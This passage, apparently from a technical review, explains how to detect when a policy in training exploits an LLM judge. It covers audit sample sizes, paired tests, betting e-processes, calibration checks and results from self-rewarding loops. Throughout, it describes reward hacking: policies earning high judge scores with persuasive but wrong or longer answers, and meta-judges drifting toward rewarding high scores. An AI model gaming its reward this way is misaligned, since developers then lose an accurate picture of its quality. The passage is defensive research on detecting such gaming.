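With 200 labels and 80% agreement, this is about 5.5 points either way. Halving it takes four times as many labels.

Comparing two rounds is harder because both figures are uncertain. With 200 fresh labels in each, agreement has to fall by about 8 points before the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. The number of labels per round that gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ is

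n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. It is the square of the sum of 1.96 (for the 5% significance level) and 0.84 (for the 80% chance of detection).

| Agreement falls from 80% to | Labels needed per round | Chance of detection with 200 per round |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | about 1,090 | 22% |
| 70% | about 290 | 64% |
| 65% | about 135 | 93% |
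| 60% | about 80 | 99% |

A weekly audit of 300 outputs would detect the five-point fall only about 31% of the time.

Small audits can therefore detect severe exploitation but are likely to miss its beginning. In the earlier example, agreement fell from 83% to 65% as persuasive but wrong answers grew from 5% to 50% of outputs. Detecting that fall would take about 90 labels per round. Detecting a fall of only five points would take about 980 per round, and persuasive but wrong answers would already make up 17.5% of outputs by then.

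These calculations assume that the labelled outputs are independent, but several outputs for the same prompt often aren't. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 records of programs that had passed the tests used in training but failed stricter ones. Some of the stricter tests were faulty, and 47.6% of the records contained programs that were actually wrong. If the records had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 1.8 points. But they were clustered by task, so the 95% interval ran from 36.4% to 60.5%, about as wide as 66 independent records would give.

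Labeling one output for each of many prompts is therefore better than labeling many outputs for a few prompts. If several outputs per prompt are labeled, the margin of error should be calculated by resampling whole prompts, as Landesberg does, rather than single outputs.

Developers also have to choose between labelling more outputs and collecting more labels on each. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated this choice on datasets with several human labels per item. Spreading a fixed budget over more items did better than collecting more labels on fewer items in all 15 budget settings, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) suggests collecting more labels per item when a comparison has to be reproducible with different raters. When its simulation took individual raters'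 habits into account, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

For a routine audit, collecting one label for most outputs and two for some seems a sensible compromise. With about 60 doubly labelled pairs per round, the audit would usually detect the fall in human–human agreement from 88% to 67% in the earlier example of near-ties.

### Why re-judging the same items is more sensitive

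A fixed gold set gives a more sensitive test of the judge because the same items appear in both rounds. Differences between easy and hard items then cancel out, which is why Arawjo favours comparisons within items. McNemar's test, a standard method for such data, uses only the items on which the judge has switched between right and wrong:

z = (newly wrong − newly right) / √(newly wrong + newly right)

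A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the judge matches the human label on 160 of 200 gold items in one round and on 150 of the same items in a later round. If it is newly wrong on 14 items and newly right on 4, z is about 2.4. Two independent samples with the same agreement rates would give a z of about 1.2.

The advantage shrinks if the judge often changes its verdicts. With 30 items newly wrong and 20 newly right, agreement falls by the same amount but z is only 1.4. Detecting a five-point fall with 80% probability takes about 280 gold items if the judge changes its verdict on 9% of them, and about 780 if it changes on 25%. People label these items only once, whereas independent samples would need about 1,090 new labels in every round.

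Some verdicts switch between runs even when nobody has changed the judge. Repeating each verdict and taking the majority reduces this noise without requiring more human labels. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a majority vote needed 11 repetitions on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from 50 repetitions.

The paired test uses a fixed set of outputs, so it can detect a change in the judge but not whether the policy is exploiting the judge. Developers can get part of the benefit of pairing with fresh outputs if they keep a set of prompts out of training and reuse it in every audit. If agreement on the same prompt has a correlation of 0.3 between rounds, the number of labels needed per round falls from 1,090 to about 760, though people still have to label the new outputs each time.

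### Testing in every round

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Ten independent tests have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Developers could run each of the ten at the 0.5% level instead, but detecting a fall in agreement from 80% to 75% would then take about 1,850 labels per round. They would also have to fix the number of tests in advance.

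A betting e-process avoids this by accumulating evidence in a way that allows a check after every label. Imagine a gambler who suspects that a judge's agreement on the gold set has fallen from its original 80%. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. The judge then re-judges gold items drawn at random, one at a time. Before each verdict, the gambler chooses a bet λ (lambda) using only the earlier results. The verdict then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

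1 + λ × (0.80 − x)

where x is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. With a bet of 1, a match multiplies wealth by 0.8 and a mismatch multiplies it by 1.8. Two mismatches followed by a match would take it from 1 to 1.8, then 3.24, then 2.59. The bet can be at most 5, because a larger one could make wealth negative.

If agreement is still 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1, so wealth does not grow on average. If agreement has fallen to 60%, the average multiplier is 1.2, and wealth typically reaches 20 after about 30 items.

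The threshold for an alarm comes from Ville's inequality, proved in 1939. In a fair game that starts with a wealth of 1, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20. If the chance of getting there were more than 5%, the gambler would end with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Raising the alarm when wealth reaches 20 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5% over the whole run, however often the developers check.

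The same idea gives confidence intervals that remain valid while labels are still coming in, so a team can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Gao and colleagues tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, and found that a DeepSeek judge agreed with the voters about 62% of the time. Their method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. A single random sample with its size fixed in advance would need about 360, so being able to stop at any time more than doubles the number of labels required. The method also assumes that the mix of outputs stays the same, so it is better suited to deciding when to stop labelling within a round than to tracking a policy across rounds.

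### Monitoring a judge with *Who Drifted*

Li's system for monitoring AI products runs two sets of betting tests. The first tests whether the judge's scores on the gold items, which Li calls anchors, have moved up or down relative to the human scores. Five scoring criteria and two directions make ten bets at once, so the alarm threshold is 100 rather than 10 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%. The second tests whether the judge's scores on new product outputs have fallen.

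Each simulated run had 1,200 new outputs, and any change came after the first 300. When nothing changed, the anchor test raised a false alarm in about 3% of runs. A rolling z-test, which repeats a standard significance test on the latest scores, raised one in 67% of runs on summaries and 75% on assistant responses. A conventional change detector, with its threshold tuned on extra data, had few false alarms but detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs on assistant responses and 40% on summaries.

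How often the anchor test caught that switch depended on how many anchors there were and how often the judge re-scored one:

| Anchors | One re-scored after every | Detected, assistant responses | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 outputs | 4 of 60 runs | 4 of 60 runs |
| 150 | 8 outputs | 37 of 60 runs | 23 of 60 runs |
| 200 | 5 outputs | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |

Li varied both settings together, so these results cannot separate their effects. Re-scoring frequency probably mattered a lot, since the smallest set-up produced only about 45 anchor scores after the switch and the largest about 180. Re-scoring needs no new human labels, so a training team with a small gold set could at least re-score it more often.

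A stricter judge can trigger both kinds of alarm, because it also lowers the scores of new outputs. Li therefore uses a guard window, a waiting period after an alarm about the product. If an anchor alarm has already sounded or sounds before the window closes, the system attributes the change to the judge. When Li told the judge to score more strictly, the system with a window of 50 outputs wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs on assistant responses. Lengthening the window to 300 reduced this number to 10, and on summaries from 5 to none. The longer window did not increase false alarms about the judge, but it delayed warnings about the product.

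The false-alarm rate may be somewhat higher for a judge that doesn't always give the same anchor the same score. Li's simulations reused stored scores, so an unchanged judge's scores never varied. If they do vary, a starting gap based on one score per anchor could be slightly wrong, and the test might eventually flag that error as a change. Scoring the anchors several times at the start would reduce this risk.

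In a training loop, neither set of bets would win when a policy exploits a frozen judge, because scores on new outputs rise while the anchor scores don't change. A bet on rising scores would not help, because scores also rise when the policy really improves.

A betting test could detect exploitation if it used fresh human labels. For each newly labelled output, x would be 1 if the judge and the labeller agreed and 0 if they didn't. Wealth would carry over between rounds, so several small audits could together trigger an alarm. If agreement started at 80%, a test with well-chosen bets and a 5% false-alarm limit would need about 30 labels to detect a fall to 60%, about 105 for a fall to 70% and about 405 for a fall to 75%.

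Those figures treat the original 80% agreement as exact. If it was estimated from only 200 labels, a safer test would raise an alarm only on evidence that agreement had fallen below 75%. Detecting a fall to 60% would then take about 55 labels, and a fall to 70% about 470. Near-ties or stricter labellers could also lower agreement on fresh outputs, so developers would still need the second human labels and the repeated gold items to find the cause of an alarm.

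Separate tests for different types of output can help when a problem affects only one type. In Li's experiments, a single test for all topics never detected a mild drop in quality confined to one topic. Separate tests by topic caught it in about 72% of runs when the main judge scored 30% of outputs. More tests require a higher alarm threshold, so a training team might start with two, one for all outputs and one for those the judge rewards.

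## Checking the judge's calibration on new samples

Agreement measures only whether the judge's verdicts match human labels. Many judges also give a score. If developers know how often people approve outputs with a given score, such as 0.9, they can estimate the quality of thousands of outputs from the scores alone. The estimate is good only while the relationship between scores and human approval holds, so developers need to keep checking it against human labels for new outputs.

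### Fitting a calibration curve

A calibration curve gives the human approval rate at each score. To fit one, developers ask people to label outputs that the judge has already scored. Suppose people label 100 outputs from round 0 at each of five scores:

| Judge's score | People approve | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 53% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 85% | 85% |

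The dip from 55% to 51% is probably noise. Isotonic regression, a standard method, fits the closest curve that never falls as the score rises, so it replaces both figures with their average. The overall approval rate stays at 60.6%.

Simpler methods fit only one or two numbers and can work with fewer labels. They adjust the log-odds of the score s, log(s / (1 − s)). Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number. Dividing by 2 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75 and a score of 0.1 into 0.25, which suits an overconfident judge. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also correct a judge that is too lenient overall.

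### How the curve goes out of date

In round 3, people label another 100 outputs that the judge scored 0.9, and they approve only 60. The residual is the actual approval rate minus the rate the curve predicts:

residual = 0.60 − 0.85 = −0.25

standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.049

The residual is about five standard errors below zero. The 85% is itself an estimate from only 100 labels. Including that uncertainty raises the standard error to 0.061, but the residual is still four standard errors below zero, so the judge's calibration at a score of 0.9 has changed since round 0.

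A calibration curve can go out of date even when neither the judge nor its error rates have changed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out that the chance that an accepted output is good depends on what share of all outputs are good. The judge from earlier rejects 10% of good outputs and accepts 30% of bad ones. If half of all outputs are good, 75% of those it accepts are good. That figure rises to 90% if the policy improves until three quarters of outputs are good, and falls to 50% if the policy worsens until only a quarter are good.

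A negative residual could therefore mean that the policy has got worse while the judge's error rates haven't changed. But in that case the judge would also accept fewer outputs. If the acceptance rate rises while people approve a smaller share of the accepted outputs, the judge's error rates must have changed, unless the shift comes from sampling error or a change in the labellers' standards.

Calibrating the reward before training does not prevent the judge's false-positive rate from rising. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies on a score calibrated on samples from before training, and the rate still rose.

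### Causal Judge Evaluation

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) turns the residual check into a procedure for comparing policies. Developers collect expensive labels for a small sample of one policy's outputs and fit a map from the judge's score to the expected label. They can then apply the map to the judge's scores for other policies. The simplest map is an isotonic curve. The recommended version also uses response length, because judges often favour longer responses regardless of quality.

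Before relying on the map for a new policy, the developers label a further 50 to 200 of that policy's outputs and calculate

mean residual = average of (label − mapped score)

If the map is still right on average, its mean error on the new samples should be zero apart from sampling error. If the mean error differs significantly from zero, the developers either refit the map with labels from the new policy or decline to estimate that policy's quality. A team that runs the test every round also needs to limit false alarms, for instance with a betting test.

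In the example, suppose 60% of round-3 outputs score 0.9 and the rest score 0.8, and people still approve 70% of those scoring 0.8. The round-0 curve predicts that people will approve 79% of all outputs, but they approve 64%. A random sample of 100 would give a mean residual of about −0.15 with a standard error of 0.05, so the curve would usually fail the test. Subtracting 15 points from the estimate would correct the average, but Landesberg and Narayan advise against doing this by default because the curve would still be wrong for individual outputs.

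The experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each answered by five policies. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 scores replaced human labels, so the results provide little evidence about agreement with people. The calibration curve was fitted to outputs from Llama 3.3 70B. It passed the calibration test for a second run of the same model, the same model with a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a policy designed to give confusing, low-quality answers, with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. This failure occurred even though all five policies answered the same prompts, so keeping the prompts fixed during training is not enough to keep a calibration curve valid.

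A deliberately unhelpful policy is easy to catch. A smaller experiment tested a case closer to what a training loop might produce. GPT-4o mini judged its own computer programs, and the mean residual, measured against unit tests, was −0.065. With yes-or-no labels, an audit of 100 outputs would detect a residual of that size only about a quarter of the time, so passing a small audit is weak evidence that the calibration map still works.

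Even with unlimited labels, passing is necessary but not sufficient, because errors can cancel. Suppose half the outputs are persuasive answers that the map overrates by 20 points, and half are terse answers that it underrates by 20. The mean residual is zero, yet training would push the policy towards persuasive answers. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking residuals separately in ten bands of score. That would catch errors that vary with the score, but errors on persuasive and terse answers with the same score would still cancel. Catching those requires checking residuals separately for each type of answer.

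Training also moves outputs to scores where the map is based on few labels. If nobody labelled an output scored above 0.9 in round 0, an isotonic curve assigns 85% to both 0.95 and 0.99. Landesberg and Narayan treat it as a warning sign when more than 5% of a policy's scores fall outside the labelled range. A policy trained to raise its scores is likely to pass that threshold, so the audit should include many of the highest-scoring outputs and weight each score group by its actual share of all outputs.

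Confidence intervals also need to account for sampling error in the calibration map. When Landesberg and Narayan ignored this error, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 15% to 52% of runs, depending on the set-up. Refitting the map on repeated resamples of the data and correcting for bias brought this share close to 95%.

### Correcting an acceptance rate

Some judges only accept or reject, which leaves no range of scores to calibrate. Developers can instead use the error-rate correction from Lee, Zeng and colleagues described earlier. Written with the true-positive rate, which is 1 minus the false-negative rate, it estimates the share q of outputs that are good:

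q = (observed − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The answer depends heavily on whether the error rates are current. Suppose the judge accepts 62% of outputs and has a true-positive rate of 90%:

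with a false-positive rate of 20%: (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 60% good

with a false-positive rate of 50%: (0.62 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 30% good

A team that measured a 20% false-positive rate in round 0 and kept using it after the rate had risen to 50% would report twice the true share of good outputs. A fixed quality threshold also becomes wrong when the false-positive rate changes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the formula in reverse to convert a target for the true rate into a target for the rate the judge reports. To ensure that 60% of outputs are good, the team would need the judge to accept 62% of them at the old false-positive rate but 74% at the new one.

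Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of the mistake. When only the false-positive rate has changed, it is

overestimate = (1 − q) × rise in false-positive rate / (old true-positive rate − old false-positive rate)

In the example this is 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.70, or 30 points. The denominator measures how well the judge originally separated good outputs from bad ones, so the correction magnifies changes more when that separation was weak.

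Fiedler also shows the problem on real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct one. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected acceptance rates put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' rates with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers widened the gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. A training team would make much the same mistake if it measured error rates on an early policy and applied them to a later one.

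Measuring the judge's error rates separately on Gemma's answers removed the false confidence, but the interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points. The judge was too poor at telling Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones for the correction to be useful.

Up-to-date error rates may also save less labelling than they seem to. Suppose a team labels 100 good and 100 bad outputs by hand to measure the rates, and the judge scores 10,000 more. By the variance formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues use, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 7 points when the false-positive rate is 20% and about 18 points when it is 50%. If the team instead labelled 200 random outputs by hand and ignored the judge, the margin would be 6 or 7 points in both cases.

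Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate when the correction gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right about 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier benchmark. For most judges, the correction therefore saves labels only if a team reuses old error rates, which is risky in a training loop. New error rates are still useful because they show what kind of mistake the judge is making.

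If the judge gives scores, a calibration curve is usually more precise than correcting an acceptance rate for the judge's error rates, because the curve uses the whole score. On 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, Landesberg and Narayan found a typical error of 0.4 points with the curve and 6.1 points with the best version of the correction.

The ranking reversed when the share of positive labels differed between the calibration set and the test set. With 30% positive labels in the calibration set and about 51% in the test set, the curve's estimate was 14 points too low, while the error-rate correction was within a point of the true value. Successful training also changes the share of good outputs, which favours the error-rate correction. Exploiting the judge changes its error rates and can invalidate both methods.

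### What 16 new labels achieved

A team whose curve fails the test has to decide how many new labels to buy for a replacement. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) offers some evidence from judges tested across domains. Eight small judges, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, estimated the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including mathematics, summarisation and code. For each judge and each of the 56 ordered pairs of domains, Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction on 24 answers from the first domain and tested it on 24 answers from the second, for a total of 448 transfers. They also fitted corrections on 16 labelled answers from the second domain.

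The results were measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). Lower scores are better. The uncorrected scores averaged 0.414.

| Method | Labels used | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the old domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 24 from the old domain | −0.052 | 34% |
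| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between 9% and 34%, but the two figures come from different methods as well as different sources of labels. With temperature scaling in both cases, new labels reduced the share of harmful transfers only from 13% to 9%, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. New labels made a clearer difference to Platt scaling, which fits two numbers and so can fit more of what is peculiar to the old domain.

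The scores were also poor to begin with. Sixteen labels and temperature scaling brought the average Brier score down to 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%. Most of the benefit probably came from making very overconfident judges less confident. A single stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, started at 0.232. Platt scaling from the old domain worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while 16 labels from the new domain improved it by the same amount and never made it worse in any of its 56 transfers.

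Afrin and Shihab tried to avoid collecting new labels by giving more weight to old-domain answers whose questions resembled the new ones. This did not work because their classifier could usually tell the two domains apart perfectly, which left almost nothing to reweight. They also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration from unlabelled outputs without further assumptions. For example, if all the new outputs look alike and get the same score, people might approve a quarter of them or three quarters, and the unlabelled data would be identical in both cases. Any single predicted approval rate would be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases.

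Moving between domains is only an analogy for moving between training rounds. Outputs from successive rounds usually resemble each other more than mathematics resembles summarisation, so an old calibration curve might remain more accurate across rounds. But the answers in these experiments were not optimised to score well with the judge, and the labels came from automatic rules rather than people. The results support using a few labels to fit a simple new correction, but they do not show that 16 labels would be enough in a training loop.

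### What rescaling cannot repair

A new calibration curve can make the judge's scores accurate on average and still leave the training signal wrong. Suppose the judge gives a bad answer 0.9 and a good answer to the same prompt 0.8. A monotone curve never maps a higher score below a lower one, so the bad answer will still score at least as high as the good one. At best, the curve is flat between the two scores and the answers tie. Reversing the scale would correct this pair but misorder every pair that the judge had ranked correctly.

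Afrin and Shihab's results show the same limit. Temperature scaling greatly improved the judges' Brier score but didn't change how often they scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, which was 61.1% of the time both before and after scaling, counting ties as half.

A strictly increasing rescaling of the judge's scores doesn't change the DPO update, because DPO uses only the judge's choice between two responses and the rescaling preserves that choice. In reinforcement learning, when the judge scores a bad answer above a good one, rescaling can change how strongly training favours the bad answer, but it can't make training favour the good one.

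A correction that uses more than the judge's score can change how answers rank. The length-based map from Landesberg and Narayan could rank a short, good answer above a long, bad one that the judge scored slightly higher. But it helps only where length predicts the judge's mistakes, and a policy trained on the corrected score may learn to produce other features that the judge overrates.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that rescaling has the same limit when the judge changes. They compared how old and new versions of three open-weight models scored machine learning research proposals. Rescaling all the scores with a single increasing function could correct a difference in average leniency, but it removed less than 8% of the variation in how the two versions' scores differed from proposal to proposal. After the move from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, the new judge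 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and no rescaling can separate proposals with identical scores.

Zhang and Yang therefore recommend recalibrating only when the whole scale has moved. If the order of the items has changed, they advise rescoring them, and if the scores have bunched together, they advise against using the new judge. Rescoring would not help against a policy that exploits a frozen judge, because the judge would put the items in the same wrong order again.

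One remaining option is to collect new human labels and use them to retrain the judge or rewrite its prompt, so that it ranks outputs differently. *PromptOps* reports that repeatedly rewriting the prompt could restore performance after deliberately induced drift, with two judge models.

The team can also switch to a different judge. It can test candidates on the audit sample without new human labels, and the pairs that the current judge ranks wrongly are the most informative. The team should hold back some labels for a final check, since the best of many candidates on one small sample may have scored well by chance.

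Otherwise the team can return to a checkpoint from before people's approval of high-scoring outputs fell. A small audit can miss the beginning of exploitation, so the last checkpoint that passed may already be affected, and it is safer to have people compare several earlier checkpoints directly. If training resumes with the same judge, the policy will probably learn to exploit the same errors again, so going back is useful mainly when the team stops training there or changes the judge first.

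## Self-judging loops measured against human rankings

When a model judges its own outputs, as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2 do, every update to the model also changes the judge. The researchers who built the first such loops in 2024 hoped that a model that got better at answering would also get better at judging. To check, they had each round's model score answers that people had already ranked. Because the answers and rankings stayed the same across rounds, this test can reveal changes in the judge. But it doesn't cover the answers judged during training, which the model writes itself.

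### Three rounds of self-rewarding

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people ranked several answers to the same prompt. They also trained it on 1,630 examples of grading an answer out of 5. A model wrote these gradings, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

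The resulting round 1 model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair, and DPO training on 3,964 such pairs produced the round 2 model. That model then labelled 6,942 pairs to train the round 3 model.

| | Without grading examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs put in the human order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
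| Answers scored 5 out of 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length (characters) | | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Most of the gain in agreement came before the model had labelled anything. The grading examples, which the researchers had filtered using human rankings, raised agreement by 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-judging added 3.0. The test set had 541 answers, with an average of 2.85 per prompt, or about 190 prompts and at least 510 pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two separate samples of that size would be almost 5 points. The judge may well have improved over those two rounds, but these figures alone are not enough to establish it.

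The wording of the judge's prompt mattered far more than the extra rounds. With a different prompt, the model without grading examples put only 26.6% of pairs in the human order. Guessing would get about half right, so Yuan and colleagues probably counted equal scores as errors. If so, some of the later gain could come from the judge giving fewer equal scores.

The judge's top scores were also less informative than its pairwise agreement suggests. In round 3, only 43.2% of answers with a perfect score were the ones people ranked first, slightly lower than in round 2. An answer chosen at random from the 541 answers to 190 prompts would be ranked first about 35% of the time. Top scores matter because the highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one in each training pair.

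The round 3 judge, with its 81.7% agreement, never labelled any training data because the experiment ended there. The judges that labelled the policy's training data had 78.7% and 80.4% agreement, and they were judging the policy's own answers, which became much longer.

Three of the researchers compared the policy's answers on 50 prompts with those of a model trained only on the human-written answers, without knowing which model wrote which. The policy's advantage grew from round to round. This is some direct human evidence that the loop improved the policy, but the researchers compared whole answers from different models and did not check the labels inside the loop. They also warned that the answers' growing length might have contributed to the measured gains, and said they had not studied whether the loop could raise the judge's scores without improving the answers.

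### What happened in later self-rewarding loops

The concern about length was justified for a smaller model. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds of self-rewarding on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares answers, rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the GPT-4 judge's bias toward long answers, rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell back to 24.0%.

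The judges in these loops were weak. On RewardBench pairs where a judge gave the two answers different scores, the Mistral-7B judge was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and the Mistral-7B-Instruct judge about 60%. Zhou and colleagues also compared the Mistral-7B judge's verdicts with the preferences implied by DPO training, which are calculated from how much more likely each answer is under the trained model than under the reference model. The verdicts and the implied preferences conflicted on about half of the pairs in every round.

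Judges from successive rounds can also disagree with each other. *CREAM* (2024) tested self-rewarding with the DPO-implied preference as the judge. With Llama 3, the models from rounds 1 and 2 ranked the same five answers to each prompt, and their rankings had an average Kendall correlation of −0.22 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order). Between rounds 2 and 3 the correlation was −0.08. Judge–human agreement measured in one round would therefore be weak evidence about the judge in the next.

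With the older Llama 2, the loop lowered average accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks from 49.4% in round 1 to 48.0% in round 2 and 40.1% in round 3. Giving less weight to labels on which successive judges disagreed prevented this decline, and accuracy reached 50.5% in round 3. Comparing each judge with the previous one requires no human labels, so any team that keeps its old checkpoints can do it. But the comparison cannot show which judge is right when they differ, or whether both are wrong when they agree.

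### Rising win rates, flat agreement

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to train the judging ability directly. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the same model then acted as a "meta-judge". It compared two judgements of the answer whose scores varied most and picked the one it considered more accurate. The winning and losing judgements formed training pairs for the judge, alongside the usual pairs of answers for the policy. To stop answers from getting longer, the method chose the shortest answer with a score near the top.

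The researchers also ran a self-rewarding baseline with the same length control but no meta-judge. Both loops started from Llama 3 8B Instruct fine-tuned on grading examples. The win rates below are length-controlled, with GPT-4 as the judge. Agreement is measured against the human rankings of Open Assistant answers.

| Round | Meta-rewarding: win rate | Meta-rewarding: agreement with humans | Baseline: win rate | Baseline: agreement with humans |
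|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 63.2% | 25.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 27.9% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 66.6% | 30.4% | 64.1% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 63.4% | 34.9% | 60.2% |
| 4 | 39.4% | 63.0% | 35.5% | 61.5% |

Over four rounds of meta-rewarding, the win rate rose by 14 points, while agreement with humans ended almost exactly where it began. The baseline's win rate rose by 10 points, while its agreement fell slightly. These agreement levels are hard to compare with the roughly 80% that Yuan and colleagues reported, because their model was much larger and they seem to have treated ties differently.

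Agreement on human-written answers also did not predict which labels would be most useful. The round 1 judge had the lowest agreement, yet the policy trained on its labels gained 4.8 points in win rate, more than in any other round. The round 2 judge had the highest agreement, and the policy trained on its labels gained 2.8 points. The comparison is rough because the researchers changed the length control between rounds and stopped judge training after round 2.

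The researchers explain the decline after round 2 by suggesting that the model's answers had probably drifted away from human-written ones. The judge learns from judgements of its own model's answers, so it could become better at judging those but worse at judging human-written ones. In that case, the decline would not mean that the training labels were getting worse.

Agreement may also have fallen because judge training ended after round 2. From round 3 on, the judge changed only as a side effect of training the policy. However, agreement fell after round 2 in the baseline too, which never trained its judge on judgements, so if both declines are real, the end of judge training cannot be the whole explanation.

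### Whether the late decline is real

The human-ranked test set had 190 prompts with 580 answers in total, which gives at least 600 pairs. Pairs for the same prompt share answers, so they are not independent. If 600 pairs were independent, the margin of error on the difference between rounds 2 and 4 would be about 5.4 points. If all the pairs for a prompt carried only as much information as one pair, it would be about 9.6 points. The observed fall of 3.7 points is well inside both margins.

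The evidence for a rise from round 1 to round 2 is stronger. The increase was 8.9 points, above the lower margin for that comparison (5.5 points) but below the higher one (9.7). Round 2 was also the best of the four rounds, and the figure after the highest of several noisy ones tends to be lower even if nothing has changed.

These margins treat the two rounds as separate samples, but both judges scored the same answers, so McNemar's test is the better choice. A fall of 3.7 points in 600 pairs means that about 22 more pairs went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and z depends on how many switched in total:

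| Pairs that switched | Newly wrong | Newly right | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (10%) | 41 | 19 | 2.8 |
| 120 (20%) | 71 | 49 | 2.0 |
| 180 (30%) | 101 | 79 | 1.6 |

The decline would therefore be significant only if the judge had changed its verdict on no more than about a fifth of the pairs, and correlation between pairs from the same prompt would probably lower that limit. The published averages do not show how many verdicts changed. To settle the question, the researchers would need to release every round's verdict on every pair, labelled by prompt, so that others could resample whole prompts. A second run of each judge would show how many of the changes were random.

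A future test would need about 2,600 independent pairs in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. Using the same pairs in both rounds would reduce that to about 580 if a tenth of verdicts switched between rounds, or about 1,160 if a fifth did.

### Changes that agreement missed

The meta-rewarding judge's scoring changed much more clearly than its agreement with human rankings. When the researchers had successive judges score the same set of answers from the original Llama model, the average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. Because the answers were fixed, this rise came entirely from changes in the judge.

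The meta-judge was the likely source. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the higher-scoring one 63% of the time in round 1 and 98% in round 2. Judge training then rewarded the model for giving high scores. The meta-judge also came to favour the judgement presented first. When both gave the same score, it chose the first one 48% of the time in round 1 and 88% in round 2.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that scores crowded towards the maximum as training went on, which made further improvement hard to detect. Measuring agreement with humans did not reveal this crowding, because agreement depends only on the order of the scores. Agreement was highest in round 2.

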